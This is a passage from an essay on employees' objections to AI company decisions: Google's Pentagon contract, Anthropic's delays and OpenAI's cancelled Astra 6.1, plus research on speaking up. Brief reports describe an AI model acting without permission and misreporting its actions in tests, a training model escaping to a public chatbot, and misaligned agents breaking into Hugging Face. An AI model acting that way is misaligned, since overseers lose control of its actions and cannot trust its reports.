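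Turner hoped Dean would tell Pichai that he couldn't stay at Google if it signed. Turner thought Google would find it hard to lose Dean, and several senior employees had signalled that they would back him. In 2018, Dean had signed a public pledge not to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons.

If Pichai asked what it would take to keep Dean, Dean would need an answer, so Turner spent his holiday days writing one. It ran to 25 pages, and he later published a generic version as *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*. It set two limits:

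- Humans would have to keep appropriate control over each use of force in which the AI helped to select or engage targets.
- Nobody could use the AI to turn bulk data into profiles of people who weren't already under investigation.

Under Turner's proposal, a seven-person body appointed by the chief scientist would review military contracts. It could only advise, but if leaders overrode its advice, the company's AI staff would learn of it in a yearly report. Turner gave Google Cloud two of the seven seats and capped delays at ten days. He also included a few provisions that he expected to trade away, such as a right to appeal to Alphabet's board. That tactic makes sense only if somebody negotiates, and employees had not used it in the petition, where they asked for less than they wanted.

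Turner and Dean had lunch on 17 March. Turner proposed that Dean lead the review body, but Dean didn't take up the idea. Turner won't discuss the rest of the conversation. He writes that he asked Dean to use his leverage against the deal, but doesn't say whether he explicitly asked Dean to threaten to resign.

He doubts that Dean ever did. If Dean had threatened to leave, Turner argues, the contract would probably contain at least some binding limits. This is fairly weak evidence, because a threat that failed would have left the same contract behind. Suppose the chance that Dean made a threat was 50% before anyone saw the terms, and that Google would have signed identical terms 60% of the time after a threat and always without one. Seeing those terms should lower the chance to

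0.5 × 0.6 ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.375

or about 38%. Turner may still be right, but the contract can't show it.

### "Get it evaluated"

On 1 April, after a week of trying to send the proposal up through management, Turner messaged Hassabis directly. He wrote that he had drafted a framework for overseeing military AI at Google, along with two standards "which can be considered separately". He added that the oversight was "advisory" and that a leading legal expert had called the framework "actually pretty good".

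Unlike the three chief executives in February, Hassabis replied. He told Turner to have two senior members of DeepMind's policy staff evaluate the proposal. The process that followed took most of April.

| What Turner did | What came back |
|---|---|
| Sent the proposal to both senior policy staff | Nothing |
| Reminded them a few days later | One referred him to more junior staff |
| Met the junior staff about a week after that | Interest, but no answer for months |
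| Went back to the senior staff | One asked him to return with updates as things developed |
| Pointed out the deadline and offered to fly to London | Nothing |

Google signed before anyone gave Turner an assessment. He learned of it at 11.45 one night from a group on the messaging app Signal.

No one in this exchange told Turner no. Hassabis delegated a long legal document to people who knew the subject, as a chief executive should. The junior staff were friendly and honest about how long they would need, and "come back with updates" is a normal thing for a busy person to write. But the signing was reported less than four weeks after Turner's message to Hassabis, so a review that took months could not have affected the decision, however good it was.

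A refusal would have been more useful to Turner. If a policy director had written "we don't recommend this", he could have responded to the reasons, gone back to Hassabis or given up and tried something else in mid-April. Without a reply, he had nothing to appeal against, and to be polite he had to wait a few days before each reminder. He seems to have seen the problem. In his last message to the senior staff, which they read but didn't answer, he wrote that they were free to decide against showing Hassabis the proposal again, but that he wanted a decision either way.

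Turner's wording had made the routing easy. As he published it, the message to Hassabis contained no request. It didn't mention the Pentagon's demands, the risk that Google would soon agree to them, or anything Turner wanted Hassabis to do. A message that offers a document invites someone to review the document. He could have written something like this instead:

> Google may soon let the Pentagon use Gemini for any lawful purpose. I think we will probably sign before July. We would then have no way to keep Gemini out of weapons that choose their own targets. Please ask Sundar not to sign without the two limits I've attached, and tell me by Friday whether you will. If Google has already ruled out such a deal in writing, I will drop this.

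Hassabis could have refused or ignored that, but he could not have answered it by sending it to the policy staff. He might also have been less willing to reply to a demand from a research scientist he barely knew. Turner got further with a mild message than most employees would expect to, and it is not known whether a blunt one would have changed the contract.

It is hard to call the proposal overruled, because no public evidence shows that it reached Pichai or that anyone with authority over the contract considered it. Turner accepts that the senior policy staff may have had a good reason for their silence. They might, for instance, have been unable to discuss a negotiation in progress.

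### Six hundred names

The broader objection did reach Google's leaders. On Monday 27 April, employees sent Pichai a letter asking him to refuse all classified military work. AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) reported more than 600 signatories. They included over 20 directors, senior directors and vice-presidents, according to The Next Web. Although the request was absolute, the part of the letter quoted in Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) is measured. The employees say they are "deeply concerned" and point out that AI systems "do make mistakes".

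The demands in this letter went beyond what some of its signatories wanted. Turner, who signed it, didn't think refusing all classified work was the right line to draw, but he thought it was better than no line. In the petition to Dean, employees had asked for less than many of them wanted. A letter with hundreds of names has to use words that everyone will accept, so it is a poor guide to what any one signer believes.

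The 600 people who signed the letter were about 0.3% of Google's nearly 195,000 employees. By early May, it had about 1,000 names. These counts may understate the opposition, because an anonymous DeepMind researcher said in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) that some colleagues had never heard of the letter. But nobody polled the rest of the staff, and many may have supported the contract or not minded it.

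Reports that Google had signed came out within about a day of the letter, so Pichai may have made the decision before he could read it. But the press had covered employees' demands for red lines since the petition to Dean, and Pentagon officials were worrying about them in March. Google's leaders almost certainly knew of the objection when they overruled it.

The contract allows the Pentagon to use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose". It also includes a statement that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But Google has no right to veto lawful uses, and it must help adjust its safety filters if the government asks. Legal experts told Nolan that the limits don't bind the Pentagon and that the terms looked weaker than OpenAI's, though OpenAI had published less of its own contract.

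### Google's side

Miller (2026) reports in *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest* that Kent Walker, by then Google's president of global affairs, defended the contract to employees the day after they sent the letter. Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the military. The DeepMind researcher complained to Nolan that the company had never clearly told employees about the negotiations or the contract.

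In July a spokesperson told Business Insider that Google had been receptive to Turner's ideas, according to the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3. Turner's own record partly supports this. Dean had lunch with him, Hassabis replied to him and the junior policy staff liked the proposal. But Google could do all this without anyone deciding whether to use any of the proposal. In May the company had also restated its commitment to a consensus that AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. That commitment matches the wording of the contract and has the same weakness, because it describes what should happen but gives Google no means of ensuring it.

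Readers have only Turner's side of the April exchange. He never quotes private conversations without permission, and he warns that readers can't verify his descriptions of them. He writes that he cut material that would have supported him because of this rule, but the rule could also hide replies that would make the others look better. He also knew of one senior person who was working hard to stop the deal, and there may have been others he didn't know about.

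A different answer from Hassabis might also have made no difference to the Pentagon, which was insisting on "all lawful" terms from every supplier. When Anthropic refused them, the government labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with military contractors. Turner agrees that the Pentagon would have rejected his limits, but says Google could then have walked away, and that an early show of independence might have encouraged other companies to hold out too. Pichai could reasonably have feared instead that Google would be punished as Anthropic was while a rival supplied the same technology.

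Hassabis has defended working with governments on other grounds, arguing in an interview that the world had become more dangerous and that nobody could take the success of democratic values for granted. He said that "nothing's changed about our principles", which had always required the benefits to substantially outweigh the risk of harm. Yet in February 2025 he had co-written the announcement of new principles that dropped Google's promises not to pursue AI for weapons or certain kinds of surveillance.

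### The people who left

Turner became much blunter once the decision was public. While still an employee, he wrote on X that he had spent two months trying to prevent the deal and called its terms "Shameful". On his last day, 9 June, he told colleagues in the internal channel that Hassabis's claim about the principles was false. He asked how he could rely on the careful oversight that was supposed to protect them if he couldn't trust a statement so easy to check. None of the messages he has published from before the signing is as harsh. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, he wrote that once Google signed, he "just couldn't do any more work".

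René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Google's Android system, also resigned over the contract. In a letter to colleagues, quoted in TechRadar's *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass*, he called his decision "unavoidable". DeepMind staff in Britain tried to gain bargaining power by asking the company to recognise two unions, and demanded an end to American and Israeli military use of Google's AI. Fortune (2026) reported that 98% of one union's members at DeepMind had backed the bid in a vote. That figure comes from the union and doesn't cover the rest of the staff.

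Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, protested more quietly at first. She had joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on AI for electricity grids, and began to question her job when she learned of Google's contract with Israel. The day after news of the Pentagon deal, she stopped working by taking sick leave and holiday, according to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026). Unless she told her manager why, this would have looked like ordinary time off. She resigned in October, six months after the signing. In an internal letter, she urged colleagues to "stay human" and called the race to deploy AI agents in today's society "a terrible idea". No public account shows that she objected before the signing to anyone who could have stopped the contract.

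Dean left in August. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* reported that he and several colleagues were founding Discovery Loop, with Google as an investor and cloud provider. Hassabis moved from chief executive of DeepMind to chairman the same day. Dean told the *New York Times* that outside a public company he could make decisions that weren't purely in its financial interest. He spoke of scientific discovery, not weapons.

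Turner praised Dean for honouring the 2018 pledge by leaving, but acknowledged that no public information links his departure to the Pentagon contract. Pichai had tried over several meetings to persuade Dean and his colleagues to stay. Those efforts support Turner's belief that Dean had leverage at Google, but by August the contract was more than three months old.

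## When have employees' objections changed a decision?

Google's employees lost the argument over the Pentagon in 2026, but they had won a similar one in 2018. The company was then helping the US military analyse drone footage under a contract called Project Maven. Nearly 4,000 employees, almost 5% of the workforce, signed a letter asking Pichai to cancel it immediately, and about a dozen resigned. By comparison, 0.3% of the workforce signed the letter of April 2026. In June 2018, Google told staff that it would let the Maven contract run out and not renew it. Reporters had also published embarrassing internal emails, and it is unclear whether the letter would have worked if those emails had stayed private.

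People can easily miss objections that changed a decision, but they can also believe an objection worked when it didn't. When a company delays a product that some staff disliked, people tend to credit the staff, though bad test results, the press or nervous investors might have been enough to cause the delay.

### A week's delay at Anthropic

The clearest case of a private objection delaying a model comes from Anthropic. In mid-February 2025, days before Claude 3.7 Sonnet was due for release, Amodei received a Slack message about it. Senior members of the safety team were concerned that, without the right safeguards, the model could help someone create biological weapons, Bloomberg Businessweek reported. Competitors were rushing out their own models, and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. According to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic*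 (2025), which summarises Bloomberg's article, he told the team to take the time it needed for rigorous tests.

The tests took almost a week. The team concluded that the model was less capable than it had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late. Amodei called the delay "painful".

The safety team had several advantages over the testers of GPT-4o's flattering update. It warned of a specific harm, and its warning reached the one person who could move the launch date. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also already required extra safeguards, a weakened model or a later launch if a model could significantly help people with basic technical knowledge make biological weapons. The team therefore only had to show Amodei that the model might have crossed the company's own threshold, without having to persuade him that biological weapons were a good reason to wait.

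The tests also took only a few days. If they had gone badly, Amodei would have faced a much longer delay, and the case doesn't show how he would have reacted.

The warning was a good one, even though it turned out to be a false alarm. If the team had thought there was a 10% chance that the model was that dangerous, and a 90% chance that the tests would catch the problem if it existed, the delay would have had a 9% chance of keeping a tool for making biological weapons off the market, at the cost of a week's sales.

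A year later, in February 2026, Anthropic gave up part of the rule that had helped them. Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* reported that unless Anthropic has a substantial lead over its rivals, it no longer promises to pause development if it thinks its models are unsafe. Holden Karnofsky, one of the originators of such policies, explained that the old commitments had created pressure to underplay models' capabilities in internal risk assessments. Politeness theory would predict this kind of softening, because reporting a danger amounts to a very large request when the finding automatically stops the company's work.

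Removing the automatic stop may therefore make the assessments more honest, but an employee whose assessment is alarming can no longer cite a promise to stop.

### Why OpenAI scrapped Astra 6.1

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization", according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* (2026). In tests, the model sometimes continued with a task without asking for permission and did not always report accurately what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* links these results to OpenAI having made the model less inclined to give up on hard tasks, because a more persistent model is harder to keep within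 its permissions.

The decision was expensive for OpenAI. Jackson (2026) points out in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that it came a day before the company's annual developer conference and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. Jackson credits OpenAI for the decision but thinks such decisions should not be left to a private company with so much to gain from launching.

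Published accounts attribute the decision to the company's own tests. None describes an employee asking leaders to stop the launch, or leaders resisting. But OpenAI's decision to overrule its testers in 2025 and release an update that flattered users may have contributed, because it led the company to promise that bad behaviour could block a launch.

OpenAI's own tests had also slowed the previous model. In early August, the company said it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in GPT-6 Astra and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the company's threshold for critical abilities and needed stronger safeguards. It released the model two days later, less than four weeks after announcing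 the slowdown.

Another halt followed the escape Robinson cites, in which a model in training reached a public chatbot on 20 September. Mint reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the training run stopped about two and a half hours later, although OpenAI's new rule gave staff 30 minutes to show that an alarm was false. The company then suspended training, tests and tool use for its most powerful models until it had added more precautions.

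Publicity seems to have led OpenAI to release former employees from their lifelong non-disparagement terms. The company did so in May 2024, about a week after *Vox* published the terms. Altman said at the time that staff had already been fixing the exit paperwork for about a month, so somebody inside may have objected first. But new paperwork for employees who left later would not have freed those who had already signed.

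There is less evidence about Google. *AI Roundup 147* mentions that the company released Gemini 3 Deep Think in December 2025 "after delays for safety evaluations", but not who asked for them.

| Decision | Did staff object first? | What probably mattered most |
|---|---|---|
| Google gives up Project Maven, 2018 | Yes | Staff and the press |
| OpenAI drops non-disparagement terms, 2024 | Former staff did | The press |
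| Anthropic delays Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 2025 | Yes | Staff |
| Google delays Gemini 3 Deep Think, 2025 | Unknown | The company's tests |
| OpenAI shelves adult mode, 2026 | Yes | Undetermined |
| OpenAI scraps Astra 6.1, 2026 | Unknown | The company's tests |

The distinction between staff and tests in the last column is sharper than it is in real companies. Employees design the tests, choose what counts as failing and decide whether to rerun a bad result. Jain's team could have set a lower bar for Astra 6.1. When a company has agreed on a threshold in advance, an employee can stop a launch by reporting a number, which takes much less courage than telling an executive that the model feels wrong.

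### Open disagreement at Anthropic

Anthropic's employees can say openly that AI is dangerous. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, wrote publicly that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and was "not clearly on track" to get one. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that Samuel Marks, who leads another of the company's safety teams, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Both posted these remarks while the company was preparing for the largest stock-market listing on record.

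That is very plain language, but neither post contained a request to cancel a launch or stop a training run, so a leader at Anthropic could agree with every word and change nothing. If Marks is right about senior staff, many leaders do agree. Unlike the executive in the invented launch meeting, who didn't know how worried the engineer was, Anthropic's executives know how worried their researchers are and share much of the worry. Softened warnings can't explain why they go ahead, because they do so expecting that a less careful company would otherwise take their place.

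The people who left Anthropic in 2026 criticised the situation more than any particular decision. Mrinank Sharma wrote in February that he, the company and society all found it hard to let values govern actions. Joe Benton, a safety researcher who left at the end of August, describes many former colleagues as "terrified" of the systems they are building. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) writes that many safety researchers at AI companies feel trapped. If their company stops, less conscientious people will take its place, and if it continues, they may take part in enormous harm. He thinks Anthropic has avoided an incident as bad as the Hugging Face break-in partly through luck.

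Jacob Coxon was harsher when he resigned on 8 September. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was "acting responsibly", and that Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first". But he told Axios he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He feared what would come next, and told Axios that a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners".

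These three accounts show that a company's staff can be very open and still feel unable to change its direction. None of them describes a leader rejecting a specific request, so they are not evidence that Anthropic overruled anyone on a launch.

### The week after Coxon resigned

Coxon's post drew more than 115 million views, and his former colleagues discussed it in private group chats. "It's what we've all been saying," one Anthropic employee wrote, according to a *New York Times* report that The Irish Times reprinted. "It's just public-facing now." Another wrote that Coxon had taken "the group chat public" and called this a good thing.

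The *Times* spoke to a dozen employees at several companies, and six said that some AI workers were now urging top executives to pause development until the technology had proper safeguards. The word "now" suggests that some of these workers had previously kept the request to themselves or made it more gently, and that one colleague's bluntness made it easier for others to speak up. The report doesn't quote any of the conversations, so readers can't tell exactly what the workers asked for or how the executives responded.

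That same week, Altman told an OpenAI staff meeting that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on Saturday 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed, and Demis Hassabis backed the effort.

The resignation and the essay were four days apart, but Amodei doesn't mention pressure from staff. He gives two other reasons: AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face break-in had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents could do.

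The leaders had also been moving in this direction for months. In January, Amodei and Hassabis both told an audience in Davos that they would prefer a slower pace, according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*. At the end of July, Altman said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", as quoted in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wrote two days before Coxon resigned that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer.

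Staff may have had more influence earlier in the summer. On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Amodei took the title of his essay from it. Altman said in September that pacing had been "a primary topic of discussions we've had at OpenAI in recent weeks" (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). So the idea had reached the leaders, and staff had helped to spread it. Coxon probably had more effect on when the leaders spoke and how many people listened than on what the leaders believed.

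The idea had also become milder. The July statement asked the government for tools that somebody might use one day, which is why OpenAI could endorse it as a company. In September some employees wanted a pause. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and Altman also said that pacing didn't mean stopping, according to ynet's *אחרי סוף השבוע המטורף*. By November Amodei was calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". The leaders publicly agreed with their worried staff but rejected the strongest version of their request.

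### What had slowed by December

The largest concrete change came from Anthropic. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, from November to January. It would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its security and alignment by then. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), dozens of engineers had moved from improving the models' abilities to safety, security and related work, and more than 100 other employees were following them. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model for research into more capable ones.

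Amodei argues that six weeks is a lot when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It looks smaller next to the speed at which Anthropic is working. METR, the nonprofit evaluator, examined the company's internal data and estimated that it was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, as reported in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. A company that works at double speed for 46 weeks and stops completely for six makes

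46 × 2 = 92

weeks of progress at the old rate, instead of 104. That is 12% less than it would have made without the delay and 77% more than it made the year before. Even this exaggerates the effect, because smaller-scale research continued.

Product launches continued too. On 22 September, ten days after Amodei's first essay, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released two models about an hour later (Willison, 2026). Anthropic released two more in November. Google, whose DeepMind chairman had backed the slowdown, released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). OpenAI cancelled Astra 6.1, but on 28 August it had started training a model significantly more powerful than GPT-6 Astra, and it told reporters so on the day Coxon resigned.

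*Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post by Tech Trenches, asks how anyone outside Anthropic could know that a pause had happened, since nobody outside saw the original date or will see the new one. Tech Trenches does believe that Anthropic moved something, because the company had already told investors about the delay in a securities filing on 26 October, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. Embedded evaluators could eventually check such dates, but Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not given them the full employee-like access they promised.

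The filing also helps narrow down what caused the delay. On 24 November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen sources who were alarmed about the gap between AI's power and people's control over it. Some wanted new training to stop, and some felt that executives were out of touch with the risks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models*. Amodei announced the delay six days later, but Anthropic had decided on it at least a month before. Those interviews therefore can't have caused it, though the pressure from staff in September could have.

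OpenAI and Anthropic both replied to Mills, and neither disputed that staff were worried. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models* quotes Anthropic as saying that it might hold back "even when it costs us" but that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The agents that broke into Hugging Face came out of an internal test, which supports Anthropic's claim about internal models. That risk is also a reason to slow down training, which a hold on releases doesn't do.

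### Staying or leaving

An employee who has objected and seen little change has to decide whether to keep trying or leave. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman called leaving an organisation "exit" and staying to try to change it "voice". He argued that loyalty makes unhappy people stay longer, giving them more time to try to change it.

Hirschman saw that exit can weaken voice, because the people who care most about quality tend to leave first, and they would also have complained most effectively. Voice works best when the people using it could leave but haven't yet. Turner was relying on this when he went to Jeff Dean at Google.

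Hirschman also described a trap for people who stay. Someone who leaves a company that endangers the public still lives with the danger. As the company gets worse, having a decent person inside seems more important, so employees find stronger reasons to stay just as their influence is failing. Leaders can also get used to the objectors who stay. Hirschman drew on an account of the Johnson administration during the Vietnam War, in which the president greeted one doubter at a meeting as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". The doubter could speak freely because everyone already knew what he was going to say. An AI company whose researchers regularly give their odds of human extinction could treat them the same way.

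The choice depends on four quantities. Staying does more good when

(I − R) − A > O

where I is the harm an employee prevents from inside, R is the harm that a replacement would have prevented, A is the harm the employee adds by helping the company go faster, and O is the harm the employee could prevent from outside.

Yoshua Bengio thinks I is too small. In his appeal of October 2026, he accepts that insiders have "vastly more information and resources" than the public, but argues that safety work at the companies isn't slowing the race enough. He also thinks O could be large. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to LawZero, the nonprofit he founded, but he writes that it still lacks time and people. Turner reached a similar view of I after months of memos and meetings. Benton is also counting on O. He left Anthropic to join METR, and argues that governments won't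 restrain AI while outsiders can't see the frontier.

Those who stay usually say that R is small or negative, because the next person in the job would care less. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, asked people who remained to consider "how to use your leverage in staying" when she announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, a group meant to help workers jointly hold companies to their safety commitments. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, makes the same argument for the whole company. He told Transformer that if it stopped training frontier models while others went ahead, it would have no real credibility to talk about the risks. But this reasoning can justify staying forever. A safety researcher may also underestimate A, because fixing a model's faults lets the company sell it sooner.

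Resigning could be good advice for one employee but bad advice for all of them. If ten of a company's 100 safety researchers leave for outside evaluators, the evaluators gain people who know where to look and the company keeps 90. If all 100 leave, nobody is left to send Amodei the message about Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The first few resignations over safety also attract more attention than the fiftieth will. Coxon's post reached a huge audience, but Benton's announcement that he was leaving, less than two weeks earlier, got far less notice.

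Better records could narrow the disagreement. Estimating I would require a dated list of objections at one company and what became of each. The list would have to be long, because if staff raised 20 objections in a year and four changed a decision, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 44%. Evidence about R would come from checking whether teams that lost their most outspoken members had successors who asked for fewer delays. The test for O is whether outside evaluators stop something that insiders had failed to stop.

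The companies already have some of this evidence. Anthropic's planning documents would show when it decided to move the start of pretraining to January. If it decided after staff pressed for a pause in September, the employees who stayed may be able to claim part of the credit for the six-week delay. If it had already decided in August, they would need a different example of their influence.

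## Which ways of raising and recording objections keep them intact?

An employee who stays at a company to change its course has to get an objection through a conversation, a meeting and a written record before anyone acts on it. Airlines, hospitals and government agencies have developed ways to keep warnings intact at each stage, and researchers have tested some of these methods.

### What to say

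Many hospitals teach their staff to use three phrases in order: "I am concerned", "I am uncomfortable" and "this is a safety issue". A nurse who sees a doctor reach for the wrong drug starts with the first and moves to the next if the doctor carries on. Everyone on the team learns that the third phrase means stop. Because the team has agreed on what each phrase means, the scale avoids the ambiguity that made "some concerns" nearly useless to the executive with 2,000 launches. That ambiguity returns if staff start calling every problem a safety issue.

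The two-challenge rule comes from aviation. A pilot who gets no adequate answer to a challenge must repeat it. If the second challenge gets no adequate answer either, the pilot must assume that the other pilot is incapacitated and take the controls. In hospitals, the last step is instead to go to someone more senior. Because the rule requires the second challenge, a captain has less reason to take it as an insult.

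An engineer in a launch meeting can't take over the decision from the product lead. If the engineer challenges the lead twice without success, the engineer needs someone else to go to, and that person has to answer before the launch.

Trials of these scripts have had mixed results. *Trade-offs between voice and silence* found that cancer-ward staff often pointed out errors with questions and gestures, which didn't always work. It recommends the two-challenge rule, citing an experiment by May Pian-Smith's team. Trainee anaesthetists in the experiment challenged other doctors more often and more effectively in a simulated operating room after learning the rule. But the team tested the same trainees before and after the lesson, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

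*A systematic review exploring the content and outcomes of interventions* reports that Daniel Raemer's team later compared practising anaesthetists who had taken a workshop with others who hadn't, and found no statistically significant difference between the groups. In both experiments, the doctors were less likely to challenge the circulating nurse, who had less power than they did. Fear of superiors therefore can't be the only thing that keeps people quiet.

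An older review, *Speaking up for patient safety by hospital-based health care professionals*, found two studies in which junior doctors spoke up more after training and three in which more staff felt able to, which is a weaker result. But the training can be short. *Effectiveness of an Immersive Virtual Reality Simulation Speak-Up Training Program* describes a 200-minute course for new nurses that covers both scripts and includes practice on simulated patients.

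Office workers have more time than an operating team to choose their words, and managers may dislike bluntness. *Say it as it is* (2019), by Lam, Lee and Sui, used an experiment and two field studies to compare explicit suggestions with questions and hints. Directness helped most in winning a manager's support when the employee was also polite or already had credibility. An engineer can be both direct and polite by saying, "I think we should move the date, and I know how hard the team has worked for it," which acknowledges the team's effort without weakening the request.

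One of the invented emails about OpenAI's tests read, "It would be good to have more monitoring on the new models during tests." With all five parts of a full warning, and figures that are also invented, it could have read:

> Nobody reads what these models write while they practise hacking. I think there is a one-in-ten chance that one of them will attack another company before we release it. That could cost the victim millions of dollars. Please stop the hacking tests until a monitor reads every transcript, which should take about a week. If two of us read 500 old transcripts and find no agent that went outside its limits, I will withdraw this objection.

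The second version is as polite as the first, but it lets the executives weigh a week's delay against a stated risk, and it offers the cheaper option of paying two people to read transcripts. It also commits the writer to a one-in-ten estimate they may not be sure of. In that case, "somewhere between 2% and 20%" would be more honest and would still give the executives far more information than "it would be good".

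### Before the discussion starts

The leader of a launch meeting can ask everyone to write down the chance of a serious problem before anyone speaks. Suppose six people write 2%, 3%, 3%, 5%, 5% and 20%. The most useful information is that one person puts the chance at least four times as high as anyone else does, and neither the average (about 6%) nor the median (4%) shows this. The leader should find out why, because an outlying estimate is a clue that somebody knows a fact the others don't. The students in Stasser and Titus's experiment rarely pooled facts that only one of them knew.

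Writing objections down before discussing them matters because people shift their views towards those they hear. In 2011 Jan Lorenz and colleagues had 144 students estimate quantities over several rounds. When the students could see one another's answers, their estimates converged and they grew more confident, but the group became no more accurate. The Delphi method is meant to keep the benefits of discussion without this effect. Experts write estimates anonymously, read a summary of everyone's answers and revise their own. Gene Rowe and George Wright's 1999 review found that Delphi groups did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, worse in one and equally well in two.

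Written estimates also make exaggeration costly, if the company keeps them. Weather forecasters have long used a penalty called the Brier score:

penalty = (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the harm happens and 0 if it doesn't. An engineer who believes the risk is 20% and writes 20% can expect an average penalty of

0.2 × (0.2 − 1)² + 0.8 × (0.2 − 0)² = 0.16

Suppose an employee believes a launch has a 20% chance of causing serious harm, and the company grades forecasts with the Brier score, which penalizes inaccuracy. Writing 20% would give an expected penalty of 0.16. Writing 60% to get attention would raise it to 0.32, and writing 5% to be polite would raise it to about 0.18. In Crawford and Sobel's model, leaders discount warnings because employees can exaggerate without penalty, and a scored record would introduce one. But the company can't score a warning that stopped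 a launch, because nobody finds out what would have happened. Serious harms are also rare enough that a useful record could take years to build.

An engineer who expects the boss to read a signed slip may still write 5%. Anonymous slips avoid this, but they need to include reasons because the leader can't ask an unknown colleague to explain.

Leaders can also give their own opinion last. In 1977 Matie Flowers trained some leaders of small groups to state their preferred solution at the start and others to hold back and invite ideas. The groups whose leaders held back proposed more solutions and brought up more facts. But holding back in the meeting doesn't help when everyone already knows what the leader wants. OpenAI, for example, sent out invitations to the GPT-4o launch party before the safety tests began.

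The psychologist Gary Klein popularised a method called the premortem in 2007. The leader tells the team to imagine that the project has already failed disastrously. Everyone spends a few minutes writing down why, then they take turns reading out one reason each. An engineer can then name a fault without seeming negative, because the leader has asked for one.

Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested the premortem in 2010 on students assessing a plan for a flu epidemic. It reduced their confidence in the plan more than listing its pros and cons did. That is useful only if the students had been too confident, which the experiment couldn't establish. Experiments from 1989 measured the reasons people came up with but didn't test whether those reasons were correct, although articles about the method often cite them as showing that it makes people 30% better at identifying why things will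 fail. A premortem can also list the password fault as number 14 of 25 dangers, with no probability and nobody assigned to it.

Some leaders appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the plan. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared this with real disagreement in experiments published in 2001, in which small groups of students discussed a compensation case. A member who sincerely held a minority view led the others to produce more and better ideas than a member playing devil's advocate did. In a related experiment, the devil's advocate tended to make people think of more reasons for what they already believed.

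A leader will therefore probably learn more by asking "Who here would wait?" than by assigning someone to argue for waiting. The assigned role does let a nervous engineer make the full case without seeming disloyal, but colleagues can dismiss that case as a performance, so the engineer eventually has to tell them it was sincere.

Some surgical teams have tried pausing during an operation for a structured briefing. In *Feeling better informed and more confident to speak up*, scrub technicians, circulating nurses and anaesthesia staff said it was easier to speak up when their surgeons held these briefings. Junior surgeons reported no change, and average ratings were around 6 out of 7 both before and after. The study measured how easy people said it was to speak up, which may differ from what they did.

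### A formal right to a decision

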